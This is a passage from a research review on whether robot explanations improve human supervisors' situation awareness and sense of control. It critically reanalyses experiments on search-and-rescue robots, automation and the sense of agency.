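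Participants' inability to respond also limits what the experiment can show about the delayed-control conjecture. Zhang's participants received their explanations after they had set their priorities and could no longer change them. Thirteen of the 17 agreed that the explanations would help them the next time they set priorities, but the experiment ended without letting them do so again. If explanations increase perceived control mainly by helping people give better instructions, this design could not have shown it.

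Some participants felt in control even though they could not intervene. One, from the group without explanations, had noticed that the robot followed the chosen settings, and felt in control because this input had led to the right rescues. None of the seven triage professionals felt this way about the values they had stated, perhaps because their instructions mattered less. In the triage task, a single stated priority could at most break a tie for a bed, while in Delft the characteristic a participant ranked highest could decide by itself who was rescued first.

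Zhang concludes that perceived control depends more on whether people consider their priorities important and see them reflected in the robot's actions. That is plausible, but it rests on a handful of comments, and the experiment did not vary how closely the robot followed the ranking.

### The predicted rise was too small to detect

Zhang also concludes that explanations do not affect perceived control. An experiment with 34 people cannot establish this, because it can rule out only large effects and its own regression predicts a small one.

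Explanations raised projection by 13.7 points, and each point of projection went with 0.017 more points of control. If better projection really does produce control at that rate, the expected rise is

13.7 × 0.017 ≈ 0.23

on a scale from 1 to 5. Since the score averages five statements, this is about what we would see if everyone in the explanation group moved up one step on one statement.

The 95 per cent interval for the difference in control runs from −0.45 to +0.41, so a rise of 0.23 and a fall of 0.23 are both well within it. The p-value of .869 means only that the observed difference was very close to zero compared with its uncertainty, not that a true difference of zero is 87 per cent likely.

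The experiment was unlikely to detect the predicted rise in perceived control. The control scores had standard deviations of 0.70 and 0.52, or about 0.62 combined, so a difference of 0.23 points is 0.37 standard deviations. With 17 people per group, an experiment would detect a difference of that size less than 20 per cent of the time at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time would take about 115 people per group. With only 17, the true difference would have to be about 0.6 points, more than the gap between frequent and infrequent gamers, to be detected that often.

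The predicted rise might also have occurred and then been offset by something else. Statisticians call a chain like Zhang's mediation: the explanation acts on control through a mediator, here projection. *Testing Mediators of Youth Intervention Outcomes Using Single‐Case Experimental Designs* sets out the usual equations. In a linear model with no missing data,

total effect = indirect effect + direct effect.

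The indirect effect is the part of the total effect that runs through the mediator, and the direct effect is the rest. In Zhang's figures, the total effect is −0.02 and the indirect effect is 0.23, so the direct effect is about −0.25. This is approximate because the regression also adjusted for gaming and the other two levels of awareness.

The time it takes to read an explanation could produce such a negative direct effect. Someone who reads about Robbie while the robot is already lifting him may know exactly whom it will rescue next and still feel unable to keep up with events. The counterfactual part could make this worse, because it describes what would have happened under different priorities when the participant can no longer change them. This may only draw attention to their lack of influence.

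Effects can cancel out like this in real data. In *Parents and Children During the COVID-19 Lockdown*, a characteristic of parents had an indirect effect of 0.20 on one measure of their children's emotional well-being and a direct effect of −0.18. The total effect of 0.02 was not significant.

Early tests of mediation required a significant total effect, so Zhang's chain would have failed them. *Applying causal mediation methods to clinical trial data* notes that an indirect effect can exist even if the treatment has no overall effect on the outcome. Zhang tested the links of the chain separately and did not estimate the indirect effect.

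There is little evidence that the effort of reading explanations cancelled out a benefit in Delft. Participants mentioned missing information, but nobody measured how long they read or where they looked. In the regression, explanations had no significant direct effect on control, though an effect could easily go undetected in a sample this small. A simpler possibility is that there was no benefit to cancel, because projection has little or no effect on perceived control.

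More participants would not help much if the questionnaire is insensitive. Only one of its five statements is directly about control. If explanations had raised everyone's rating of that statement by one point and left the other four unchanged, the control score would have risen by only 0.2. In the triage follow-up with 21 people, a related questionnaire showed no significant difference in perceived control even when the agent made every decision itself.

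Van den Bosch and colleagues, who ran that follow-up, came to doubt this kind of rating in general, because people have to rate how something felt earlier and may not recall it vividly. The researchers suggest reconstructing the situation afterwards, having people make the decision again, and interviewing them about it. Zhang's interviews partly did this, and they brought out the complaint about overriding the robot, which none of the five statements covers.

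### The robot had already given some of the answers

The gain in projection has a problem of its own. In the last round, participants answered six projection questions:

- Whom will the robot rescue next?
- Why that person?
- How many seconds will it take to reach that person, rescue them and bring them back?
- What would the robot do if Robbie's level of injury were high instead of middle?
- What would it do if Lena's difficulty to rescue were low instead of high?
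- What would it do if Simone's level of injury were high instead of low?

The explanation contained the answers to the questions about whom and why. In this round only, participants also had ten seconds to look over the task information before they answered. If the explanation was still on the screen, they could have looked up those two answers there.

The three what-if questions are a much better test. For the participant who ranked injury first, a severe injury would move Simone from last place to first. Making Lena easier to rescue would not change the order, because difficulty to reach already separates her from Robbie. The counterfactual part of the explanation does not reveal these answers, because it covers changes to the priorities rather than the changes to the victims that the questions ask about.

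Zhang reports a single score for all six questions, so we cannot tell which questions produced the gain. Each group of seventeen people gave 102 answers. The group without explanations averaged 26.5 per cent, or 27 correct answers, and the group with explanations averaged 40.2 per cent, or 41 correct answers, a difference of 14. The questions about whom and why account for 34 answers in each group, so they could have produced the entire gain.

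The scores are also low. Someone choosing at random would have a one in three chance on the question about whom, one in six on the question about why, and one in three on each what-if question. Even if they never guessed the time correctly, they would average 1.5 correct answers out of six, or 25 per cent. The group without explanations scored 26.5 per cent, hardly better than guessing. Those with explanations averaged 2.4 correct answers, although the robot had told them two of the six. Some of them had probably not read the explanation or not connected it with the question.

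The experiment therefore gives good reason to think that a robot's announcement helps some people say what the robot will do next. It leaves open whether explanations taught anyone the rule behind the robot's choices. A supervisor needs to know that rule when a new victim turns up, or when the robot is about to do something its last message did not cover.

After the task, participants who had received explanations also judged which part was more useful. Fourteen of 17 chose the counterfactual part as better for understanding causes, and 11 thought it better showed that the robot had understood their values. They were almost evenly split on prediction, with nine choosing the counterfactual part even though the consequential part states the robot's choice outright. The questionnaire showed both parts, and some participants had skipped the counterfactual part during the task, so their answers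 are better evidence of which text they liked than of which one had helped them.

The experiment also does not show that explanations help projection more than perception or comprehension. Zhang tested perception in the first round, comprehension in the second and projection in the third. By the projection questions, participants had already watched two rounds, and they had fewer victims to track and the extra ten seconds. The explanation group had also had two rounds to get used to the messages. Any of these differences could make an effect show up in the third round that would not have shown up in the first.

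The comprehension test was particularly weak. Its two questions were about how many seconds the robot takes to reach a victim and to rescue them. These have little to do with understanding what a situation means, and the explanations contained no times. The first round included a question about why the robot would choose a certain victim, but Zhang's count of eight, two and six questions per level suggests that it was scored as perception.

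### Awareness and control went together, but why?

The correlation between awareness and perceived control is the most encouraging result for the idea that prediction makes people feel in control, but at least part of that correlation may come from the questionnaire.

Two of the five control statements come close to measuring awareness. One is that it was simple to keep an overview, which a person who knows what is going on will probably agree with. The other is that the robot's choice matched what the participant thought, which could mean either that the robot did what they expected or that it did what they would have done. Participants who read it the first way were rating how well they predicted the robot.

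Such overlap can produce a sizeable correlation by itself. Suppose that projection correlates at 0.5 with each of these two statements and not at all with the other three, that answers to all five vary equally, and that the statements are otherwise unrelated. The average of the five would then correlate with projection at about 0.43. The close match with the 0.42 that Zhang found is a coincidence of the numbers chosen, but the example shows that a correlation of this size could arise even if projection had nothing to do with the answers to "I can feel control over the system". Correlating projection with that statement alone would be a simple check, but Zhang reports only the average.

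Even a clean correlation would not show the direction of causation. Participants who felt in control from the moment they set their priorities may have watched more closely and so learned more about what the robot was doing. The test itself could also have affected their ratings, because someone who has just struggled with six questions about the robot's next moves may hesitate to agree that keeping an overview was simple.

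Another factor could have raised both scores, such as interest in the task or understanding that the robot followed their ranking. That understanding would help people predict the robot, and could also make its actions feel like the result of their own decisions. The participant who felt in control because the robot followed the settings fits this explanation. According to *A cautionary note on the power of the test*, identifying a mediated effect requires assuming, among other things, that there are no such unmeasured common causes. The regression adjusted for gaming frequency, but not for interest or for how well people had understood the robot's rule.

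If overlap and common causes account for part of the link, then the estimate of 0.017 points of control per point of projection is too high, and so is the predicted rise of 0.23. If the true rise were half as large, a study would need four times as many people, about 450 per group, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Some laboratory experiments have tested the link more directly by varying how well people can predict a machine and then measuring their sense of agency.

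## Laboratory experiments on automation and the sense of agency

In Delft, predicting a machine was only correlated with feeling in control of it. The best evidence on whether prediction causes that feeling comes from laboratory tasks with simulated aircraft, clouds of dots and simple keypresses. In these tasks, psychologists measure the sense of agency, which is narrower than perceived control because it concerns a particular event, such as a turn or a tone, rather than a whole mission.

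### Where the feeling might come from

According to the comparator account, the brain predicts the result of each movement and compares it with what actually happens. Someone who pushes a joystick left expects the cursor to go left. If it does, she feels that she moved it, but the feeling weakens if the cursor drifts right. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022), a review of research on agency and automation, reports that many studies have found this pattern.

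In the comparator account, predictions come from a person's own motor commands, and the rescue robot's supervisor gives none while the robot drives to the basement. Explanations improve her predictions of what the robot will do, but the account supports using them only if we assume that knowing the robot's next move works in the same way as predicting the movement of one's own hand.

The rival view is that people infer afterwards, from cues, whether they caused an event. The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed three such cues: a thought about the event came shortly before it, the event fitted the thought, and there was no other obvious cause. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) describes an experiment in which Wegner and his colleagues tested this idea. Participants kept their arms at their sides while an experimenter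 behind them reached through the sleeves of their smock. They reported some control over the experimenter's arms, particularly when they heard each movement announced in advance.

An announcement can therefore make people feel some control over movements they did not make. A robot that announces its next rescue makes its supervisor think of the rescue just before it happens. However, the supervisor can see that the robot is doing the work, whereas in the experiment, the experimenter's arms were where the participants' own arms would normally be.

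*Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* (Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that prediction may matter less than either account implies. In two experiments, people aimed at targets on a screen, and the researchers manipulated what the screen showed. If a movement that should have missed was shown as a hit, the result contradicted the person's prediction but matched their goal. Only the match with the goal determined how much agency people felt. If this holds for robots, a supervisor who wanted the robot to stop but correctly predicted that it would pass the boy would not feel more in control because of that prediction.

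### Intentional binding

Researchers often measure agency indirectly, because people may rate their control as they think they should. The usual indirect measure is intentional binding, in which an action and its effect seem closer together in time than they are.

In the classic method, people watch a rotating clock hand and report where it was when they pressed a key or heard a tone. For example, a participant's reports might be accurate on average when the key press and the tone occur separately. When each press produces a tone 250 milliseconds later, she might report the press 15 milliseconds too late and the tone 45 milliseconds too early. Her perceived interval is then 250 − 15 − 45 = 190 milliseconds, and the binding effect is the 60-millisecond difference. Many experiments on automation use a quicker method and ask people how long the interval lasted.

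The case for treating binding as a sign of agency began with a comparison of voluntary and involuntary movements. *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* (2024) recounts that when researchers triggered the movement with a magnetic pulse to the brain, the interval between the movement and its outcome seemed longer instead of shorter. But binding also disappeared when people believed that the two events were causally unconnected, and it may depend more on belief in a causal link than on intention. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* (2024) cites evidence that binding occurs wherever people see a cause and its effect, and that predictability and attention contribute to it. If so, a supervisor could show binding between a robot's signal and its next move without feeling that she had caused either.

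*The sense of agency in near and far space* (2026) argues that an error in estimating an interval counts as intentional binding only if researchers compare it with a suitable baseline, and that it is a misinterpretation to say binding measures an implicit sense of agency. Several of the automation experiments have no such baseline. In *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (2026), binding tracked agency when two people worked together but not when a person worked with a computer. Direct ratings have faults too, but they are probably the safer guide to the sense of agency when people supervise robots.

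### When automation takes over, step by step

The best-known experiment on automation and agency used both measures. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012), 13 people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA supervised a simulated plane. None of them were expert at controlling aircraft. The plane had to change heading whenever another aircraft blocked its path. At the lowest level of automation, the participant chose the new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it. At the second level, the system chose the heading and showed it on the display. At the third, the system also set the heading, and the participant only pressed the button. At the highest level, the system did everything.

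After 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, participants received a message on whether they had avoided the other aircraft. They estimated this delay on every trial. After each block of nine trials, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt that they had caused the manoeuvre.

The ratings fell and the estimated delays grew longer with each step the system took over. Both effects were large for such a small sample. Automation explained 79 per cent of the variation in ratings and 69 per cent in estimates, after the analysis excluded other differences.

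Unpredictability does not easily explain this loss of agency. At the second level, the display showed participants the new heading before they set it, so they had a good idea of where the plane would turn. They still felt less responsible for the manoeuvre than when they had chosen the heading themselves. Making the decision seems to give people a sense of agency that knowing about it does not. The rescue robot's supervisor, who learns from a message that the man in the basement is next, also lacks the agency that comes from deciding.

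The timing results are less convincing. Automation made no significant difference at the shortest delay, although other laboratories generally find binding at even shorter delays. Berberian and colleagues suggest that the time window for binding depends on the task. Alternatively, people who had just chosen and set a heading may have had less attention left for judging time. The experiment also had no baseline, and at the highest level of automation there was no keypress, so people timed the interval from a green light and a sound.

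Across the four levels of automation, each participant's ratings tended to fall as their estimates rose (average r = −0.84). Berberian and colleagues took this as support for using binding to measure agency. But each correlation is based on only four points, and any two quantities that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly across them.

Automation can increase the sense of agency. Pagliari and colleagues describe a game in which people moved a dot while a computer ignored their wrong commands. When the dot responded with a delay, which made the game very hard, people felt more agency with this help than when the computer carried out every command. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021) reports a tracking task in which agency rose with assistance at first, because people performed better. Above about 90 per cent automation,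 agency fell, although performance kept improving. In *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability*, Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023) explain that it fell because people could no longer credit themselves with the good results. A person who supervises an autonomous robot is normally past the level of automation at which agency starts to fall.

### Announcing an action and giving a reason

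If people struggle with automation partly because they cannot tell what it will do, announcing its actions should help. Le Goff, Rey and colleagues (2018), in *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, tested this in two experiments with another aircraft supervision task, in which messages told people what the system was about to do. The messages improved performance and acceptance of the system. According to Pagliari and colleagues, the messages also increased the sense of control.

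This is the most direct support for the idea that prediction makes supervisors feel in control, and it differs from the result in Delft. However, the messages may instead have kept people's attention on the task, or people may have felt more in control because the task went better. Pagliari and colleagues note that judgments of agency follow performance closely, even when people know that something else is largely responsible for their success.

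Le Goff and colleagues tested announced intentions. A rescue robot announces an intention when it reports "I am turning towards the stairs", and its supervisor can then predict the turn without knowing its purpose. If the robot adds "to reach the man in the basement", she also knows its longer-term intention, which explains the turn but not the choice of victim. To explain that choice, the robot would have to say that the man's injuries are worse than the boy's.

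Experiments on agency rarely include that last step. In a conference poster, *Sense of Agency in Human–AI Interaction*, Le Bars, Houdoyer and colleagues (2023) report that the implicit sense of agency in simulated autonomous driving was highest when the car explained both its immediate and its longer-term intentions. This suggests that some knowledge of purpose adds to the effect of an announcement. The result does not show whether drivers would feel still more agency if the car justified its purpose, or whether they would report more control if asked.

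Vantrepotte and colleagues instead showed people how confident the system was in its decision. In their earlier experiment, *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* (2022), people had a stronger sense of agency, performed better and were more accepting of the system when they saw this information. The 2023 experiment, with 34 people in the analysis, also varied how often the system was right. Participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and pressed an arrow key to avoid it. They chose the key themselves on some trials and had to press the system's choice on others. They then estimated the delay between the key press and the sound that followed it.

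The confidence display had modest but fairly clear benefits for performance and acceptance. When people chose freely, they were right on 82 per cent of trials with the display and 79 per cent without it. They also rated the system as more useful with the display (59 versus 54 out of 100).

The results for agency are much harder to interpret. Displaying the system's confidence made no significant difference to binding overall, although the paper's abstract reports that the more explicable system increased agency. With the display, people underestimated the delay by 184 milliseconds when the system was often wrong and by 121 milliseconds when it was usually right. Taken at face value, this means they felt the most agency when the system was least accurate. Without the display, they underestimated the delay more when the system chose for them (156 milliseconds) than when they chose freely (121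 milliseconds).

Vantrepotte and colleagues argue that binding here reflects how much mental effort people put in, because they have to work harder with an unreliable assistant. That is reasonable, but it makes binding weaker evidence that an explanation has made anyone feel in control. People found the most reliable system the most useful, so a designer who picked the system with the strongest binding would have picked the one they found least useful.

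### Feeling responsible for an instruction

Didion and colleagues studied a situation closer to that of the rescue robot's supervisor, in which a person gives an instruction and a computer acts on it. In their second experiment, with 47 people in the analysis, participants played a game in which they pressed a key, a synthetic voice answered "left" or "right", and a ghost on the screen moved that way, winning or losing points. Participants chose the direction with an arrow key in one condition, while in the other they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random.

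People mostly judged that they had caused the movement when they had chosen its direction, and that they had not when the computer chose it. Winning points made little difference to these judgments, since people took little credit for lucky movements.

The binding results were different. People underestimated the interval between their keypress and the voice by about 42 milliseconds on average, but not the interval between the voice and the movement. Being able to choose the direction changed neither result. Didion and colleagues conclude that people had no immediate feeling of agency over the outcome and took responsibility only on reflection.

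The evidence that the feeling was missing is weak. The second interval ran from the computer's voice to the ghost's movement, so it did not include the person's own action. The analysis also used regression residuals, which average about zero across all trials. So if people underestimate one interval relative to this average, they will usually appear to overestimate the other or judge it correctly.

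The judgments are more useful because they suggest that people feel an instruction's results are theirs only when the instruction makes a visible difference. This could help explain why the triage professionals did not feel that stating their values gave them control. The game did not test how much delay people can experience before they lose that feeling, because the ghost always moved within 1.3 seconds of the keypress.

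### From two-second trials to a long mission

In Berberian's experiment, the delays each participant had to judge totalled 54 seconds. The rescue robot's supervisor may wait ten minutes between submitting her priority list and seeing the robot pass the boy. Binding can't measure her sense of agency over such a period, because nobody could notice a shift of 60 milliseconds in ten minutes, and she may not have pressed anything to mark the start of the interval.

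Short trials also make messages easy to use, because the participant has only one event to follow and sees the result almost at once. In the triage study and in Delft, people skipped explanations because other things were happening at the same time. A message that increases the sense of agency over a single aircraft turn might not do so for a supervisor tracking three victims, or might make her feel that she is falling behind.

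The laboratory task was also more repetitive than a real mission. Vantrepotte's participants completed 432 trials over two sessions, with feedback after each one, so they had plenty of opportunity to learn how the system behaved. A supervisor might see her robot choose between victims only a few times in a mission. If she has time to read a good explanation, she has more to gain from it than someone on the four-hundredth trial. Laboratory results could therefore underestimate the value of explanations while overestimating how easily people absorb them.

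Didion and colleagues asked people to what extent they had caused a particular movement, a practice that would transfer well to human-robot teams. Soon after a rescue, researchers could ask a supervisor to what extent she had caused the robot to choose that victim. Her answer would be easier to interpret than an average of end-of-mission ratings of overview, comfort and responsibility.

### Control that people feel but do not have

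People can feel more in control without gaining any influence. In *Explicit Sense of Agency in an Automatic Control Situation*, Nakashima and Kumada (2020) had 27 people press a key to stop a circle moving across a screen. On three quarters of the trials, the circle stopped by itself, whatever they did. Participants knew that there would be such trials, but not which ones. After each trial, they rated from 1 to 100 how strongly they felt that they had stopped the circle.

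On the automatic trials, people felt more agency when a target showed where the circle should stop, and when the circle slowed down gradually instead of stopping abruptly. With both features, their ratings were no longer significantly lower than on trials where the key really worked (p = .067). This was partly because people could no longer tell the two kinds of trial apart, as both features also lowered ratings on the trials where they did have control.

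These participants had to press a key every time, and Nakashima and Kumada expected no sense of agency without the key press. A supervisor who only watches may therefore be less open to the illusion, although the experiment with the borrowed arms shows that an announcement can create some feeling of control even in people who do nothing. If the supervisor has a button to confirm each rescue, but the robot proceeds whether or not she presses it, she is in much the same position as Nakashima and Kumada's participants.

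Pagliari and colleagues accept that inducing such illusions raises ethical questions, which they weigh against the benefit of keeping operators engaged. Engagement helps if it lets a supervisor notice sooner that the robot has stopped responding. But the illusion may also lead her to delay calling for help because she believes she can still redirect the robot, or to blame herself for a death she could not have prevented.

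## Search-and-rescue teams: how much a robot should say, and when

A rescue robot can report every room it enters, give a reason for every move, or keep quiet until it needs help. Its messages can be useful to its human partner, but they take time to read, and in both the triage study and the Delft rescue experiment busy people left explanations unread. Researchers have therefore compared robots that say more with robots that say less. Their experiments measured awareness, trust and teamwork, but not perceived control. Participants also had different jobs, from carrying victims alongside the robot to watching its camera feed, so some results apply to supervisors better than others.

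### A robot that reports, explains or stays silent

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022), in *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, had 72 people carry out rescues with a simulated robot. Participants used the keyboard to move a figure around a map, searching nine areas for eight injured people and animals. The team had to bring them to safety in a set order within ten minutes. The robot also searched and carried victims, so participants were its partners rather than its supervisors. They could see the robot only when it was within two squares of them.

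The robot had four communication styles, and 18 people worked with each:

- Silent: it sent a message only when it needed help.
- Transparent: it reported what it knew, what it was doing and what it had decided.
- Explainable: it added reasons to these reports.
- Adaptive: it usually gave a reason once and then dropped it, and in the last five minutes it sent only the most important messages.

Everyone did the task twice, once with low and once with high interdependence, which is how much the human and robot need each other to complete it. With low interdependence, the human and the robot each had four victims to rescue and their own drop-off point. With high interdependence, they shared one list of eight victims and one drop-off point. The robot also could not carry critically injured adults or tell boys from girls, so it had to ask for help.

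The researchers measured awareness of the robot with a freeze-probe test. They paused each task twice and asked eight questions about the robot's behaviour, nearly all with five possible answers. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

| Robot's style | Low interdependence | High interdependence |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 18.1 | 56.3 |
| Transparent | 42.4 | 59.1 |
| Adaptive | 44.1 | 68.9 |
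| Explainable | 47.1 | 70.9 |

With low interdependence, situation awareness was 24 to 29 points higher with the three robots that communicated than with the silent one, a difference of about 1.6 to 1.7 standard deviations. With high interdependence, only the explainable robot was significantly better than the silent one, by 14.7 points, or about one standard deviation. Communication style accounted for 32 per cent of the variation in awareness when interdependence was low and 16 per cent when it was high.

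### Why silence did less harm when people needed the robot

Participants with the silent robot and separate lists scored close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five answers, so they knew practically nothing about what the robot was doing. They could rarely see it, and they did not need to know where it was to rescue their own four victims. Participants knew more when the robot sent any kind of report, with or without a reason.

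With a shared list, the silent robot's partners scored 56 per cent. They had to keep track of the robot to avoid fetching the same victim, and its requests for help revealed some of what it had found. Verhagen and colleagues doubt that the requests explain the whole rise, and suggest that people pay more attention to a robot they depend on. The two tasks also had different questions, which may account for some of the rise.

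These participants already knew a good deal, so plain reports added only three points, but they could still learn something from the robot's reasons. A partner who reads that the robot is heading for a certain room knows where it will be. If she also reads that it is going there to pick up the elderly man, she knows which victim it is dealing with and can start looking for the next one on the list.

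It is not clear that only explanations work, because the adaptive robot scored just two points below the explainable one. Judging from the averages and standard deviations, the adaptive robot's lead over the silent one had a p-value of about .08 after correction for the six possible comparisons, just above the usual .05 threshold. Giving a reason once may be nearly as good as repeating it.

The explainable robot also did not do significantly better than the transparent one in either task. It led by 11.8 points when interdependence was high, but the p-value, which would be about .02 without the correction, was above .1 with it. This comparison is the most similar to the Delft rescue experiment, where both groups could follow the robot on the screen and explanations raised overall awareness by 10.6 points. The two estimates are similar, though both are imprecise.

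Supervisors usually have a display that shows where the robot is, so for them the differences between reporting and explaining are more informative than the large gains over silence. They may also have more time to read than someone carrying victims. But they have no rescue work of their own that forces them to keep track of the robot. In that respect they are more like the participants with separate lists, for whom reasons added only about five points to plain reports.

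### Explanations and reliance

Explanations also changed how people and robots divided the work. Verhagen and colleagues defined reliance as the percentage of victims whom the participant found first but the robot rescued. People relied more on the explainable and adaptive robots than on the silent one, and more on the adaptive robot than on the transparent one. The researchers suspect that people who read why the robot was going somewhere were more willing to let it finish the task.

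Relying on the robot was sensible here, because it followed its rules without error and asked for help when it reached its limits. The experiment cannot show whether explanations would also have made people rely on a robot that was about to make a mistake. Supervisors would need to know this, since their main task may be to notice such mistakes.

Reliance on the robot fell sharply when interdependence was high. Verhagen and colleagues link this to a fall in trust, but the task itself explains part of it. The robot could not carry critically injured adults, so its human partners had to carry them, however much they trusted the robot.

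Communication style had no significant effect on team performance, a score that combined speed, the number of victims rescued and whether they arrived in the right order. However, teams tended to perform better when people had better awareness. Each additional 10 points of awareness was associated with 2.7 more points of performance when interdependence was high, and 1.0 more when it was low. If awareness caused performance to rise at the higher rate, the explainable robot's 14.7-point awareness advantage over the silent robot would raise performance by about four points. An experiment with 18 people per style could easily miss an effect of that size.

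Participants did not report a significantly higher workload with explanations than without, and they trusted all three communicating robots more than the silent one. Adding reasons to reports did not increase trust further, nor did it increase participants' sense of understanding the robot.

### Explaining unprompted, on request or never

A robot that explains everything may interrupt people, while one that waits for questions depends on people knowing what to ask. Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*, compared these approaches in a study of 60 people, set in a partly collapsed building made in the video game Minecraft. Participants believed the robot was autonomous, but a trained researcher was steering it and answering them by text chat with scripted phrases.

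Participants watched the robot's camera feed and marked victims, blocked passages and new openings on a paper floor plan. They did not drive the robot or carry anyone, so they were closer to supervisors than Verhagen's participants. However, they had their own mapping task and could not overrule the robot's choice of route.

In each of two 20-minute missions, the robot had to depart from its planned route because of four blockages and four openings. Each group of 15 people had a different arrangement:

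- Always explain: the robot gave the reason for a detour without being asked, and answered further questions.
- Explain if asked: it gave reasons only on request.
- Trained to ask: the robot also gave reasons only on request, but participants had practised starting the conversation with a question.
- Never explain: the robot still reported where it was going, but answered requests for reasons by apologising that it could not help.

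The researchers added the training after a pilot in which most people did not ask the robot for information.

Chiou and colleagues measured what they call shared situation awareness by the percentage of blockages and openings that participants marked correctly on the map, and team performance by the percentage of victims marked correctly. The map score shows whether people noticed how the building had changed, which is mainly perception, but not whether they could predict the robot's next move. People could also correct their maps as they went along, which a freeze-probe test does not allow.

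The four arrangements did not differ significantly in shared awareness (p = .136), team performance (p = .728) or workload (p = .424). In pairwise comparisons, people whose robot always explained had better maps than those trained to ask (p = .020). The researchers did not correct this p-value for the six possible comparisons, and a strict correction would raise it to .12. People whose robot always explained did not have significantly better maps than those whose robot never did.

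The comparison may have been slightly biased against the robot that always explained, because its group had the least experience with Minecraft. That group rated its experience at 3.3 on a scale up to 7, compared with 5.7 in the group that received explanations on request.

### More messages without a better map

The training made people talk more. They requested more information than any other group, but mostly asked where the robot was or what it had found. They did not ask for reasons more often than people who used the same robot without the training, and their maps were no better.

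Chiou and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. To get information by asking, a person has to realise what she needs, write and send the question, watch for the answer and take it in. While she types, she may miss a new opening on the camera feed. If the robot volunteers the information, she only has to notice the message and take it in. A person may ask many questions because she has lost track of the situation, so the number of messages is a poor sign of awareness.

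The paper nevertheless concludes that a moderate number of explanations was best for awareness and performance. This conclusion comes from regressions across all groups, and there are several reasons to doubt it. The researchers counted only answers to "why" questions as explanations, not reasons the robot volunteered. The regressions therefore used the number of explanations people asked for and received, which depends on the person as much as on the robot.

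The best number would also be tiny. The regression for awareness has a coefficient of 8.65 for the number of explanations and −3.80 for its square. If these refer to plain counts, predicted awareness is highest at

8.65 ÷ (2 × 3.80) ≈ 1.1

explanations per mission. That is about one answered question in 20 minutes. For the robot's unprompted messages, the coefficients in the performance regression even describe the opposite curve, in which a middling number goes with worse performance than a low or high one. The analysis also treated each person's two missions as if they came from different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

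A simpler reading is that explanations had little to add in this task, because the camera usually showed the debris that had forced the robot to turn round. Participants needed the reason only if they had looked away. Chiou and colleagues suggest that explanations may matter more where the goals of person and robot could conflict, as they could for the supervisor whose robot drives past an injured boy. Her camera feed shows that the robot has not stopped, but not that it has ranked the man in the basement above the boy.

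### When the robot breaks down

Explanations should be more valuable when a robot fails, because the person has to find out what went wrong. The same laboratory tested this with about 60 people, who watched recorded Minecraft missions they believed were live. Sometimes the robot stopped because it was stuck, had overheated or had another fault. Participants had one minute to identify the problem and report it to an incident commander, who recommended what to do.

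The researchers varied whether the robot answered any question about the mission or only questions about its location. They separately varied whether participants had a live map with warning icons for problems such as fire and low battery, or just a fixed map. The awareness score combined points for finding victims and hazards with points for noticing and correctly identifying the robot's faults.

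People with neither full answers nor the live display had lower awareness scores than each of the other three groups. Those three groups did not differ significantly from one another, so the study gives no good evidence that answers worked better than icons, or that having both was better than having one. The scoring also favoured anyone with access to the information, because participants could earn points by repeating what they learned from the robot's reply or an icon, such as that the robot was stuck.

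Many of these answers, such as confirming that the robot was stuck, provided transparency rather than explanation. The result therefore resembles Verhagen's finding that, when interdependence was low, some information was much better than none but its form made little difference.

Trust in the robot did not differ significantly between groups that received different amounts of information. It fell between the first mission, which had two breakdowns, and the second, which had six.

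Participants were supervisors for most of the mission but became partners during a breakdown, when the robot could not continue until they identified the fault or a minute passed. The findings should apply fairly well to a supervisor who has to diagnose a stranded robot, and less well to one whose robot is working normally but making choices she does not understand.

### Explanations that people prefer

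If people have time for only a few explanations, the type of explanation may matter more than the number. Kap (2022), in *The Influence of Adapting an Agent's Explanation Style*, tested this in Delft with 46 students and recent graduates, who each led a simulated rescue team. During the search, the robot sometimes acted by itself, sometimes gave advice and sometimes asked for it, for instance on whether to clear a blocked entrance. The leader then drew up a rescue plan for a second robot to carry out. As supervisors, the participants had real influence but could not steer either robot.

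Kap had planned to fit the type of explanation to the leader's role and the situation. In a preliminary survey, people imagined themselves as the leader in various rescue scenes and ranked five types of explanation. Feature attributions, which name the facts behind a decision, ranked first on average in every kind of situation. Following this ranking would have meant always giving the same type, so Kap had the robot alternate between feature attributions and the second-ranked type, which was a contrastive explanation when the robot acted by itself and a confidence explanation when it gave or requested advice. For the comparison group, the robot chose types at random.

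The "adapted" robot therefore gave explanations that other people had liked, and did not adjust to the individual leader. Its advantage in satisfaction is not very surprising:

| Measure | Random types | Adapted types | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with explanations (1–7) | 5.07 | 5.87 | .046 |
| Trust (1–7) | 4.84 | 5.32 | .016 |
| Robot seemed understandable (1–7) | 5.33 | 5.99 | .006 |
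| Situation awareness (0–100) | 82.1 | 83.9 | .46 |
| Survivors rescued (per cent) | 34.4 | 36.2 | .43 |

People who found the robot easier to understand did not demonstrably know more about what it was doing.

The awareness test, however, was too easy to settle the matter. Kap paused the mission only once, after two and a half minutes, and gave partial credit for very inaccurate answers. Placing the robot at (15, 15) on the map when it was at (30, 30) still earned 6 points out of 10. Every participant scored above 60, which left little room for better explanations to raise scores. Both groups also received explanations throughout, so we cannot tell from the high scores whether explanations helped at all.

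Leaders with the adapted robot trusted it more but followed its advice less often, 4.7 times on average compared with 6.2. Kap suggests that they understood the robot better. They might have felt more able to judge the robot's advice when they knew which facts it was based on and how certain the robot was. When asked what had influenced their decisions, participants most often mentioned the robot's stated certainty.

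In Verhagen's experiment, by contrast, explanations increased reliance, but the two measures are not equivalent. Verhagen measured whether people left a victim to the robot, which is a way of dividing up the work, whereas Kap measured whether a leader let the robot's advice influence her own decision. Kap's measure is more relevant to supervisors, and it suggests that explanations people like do not necessarily make them compliant.

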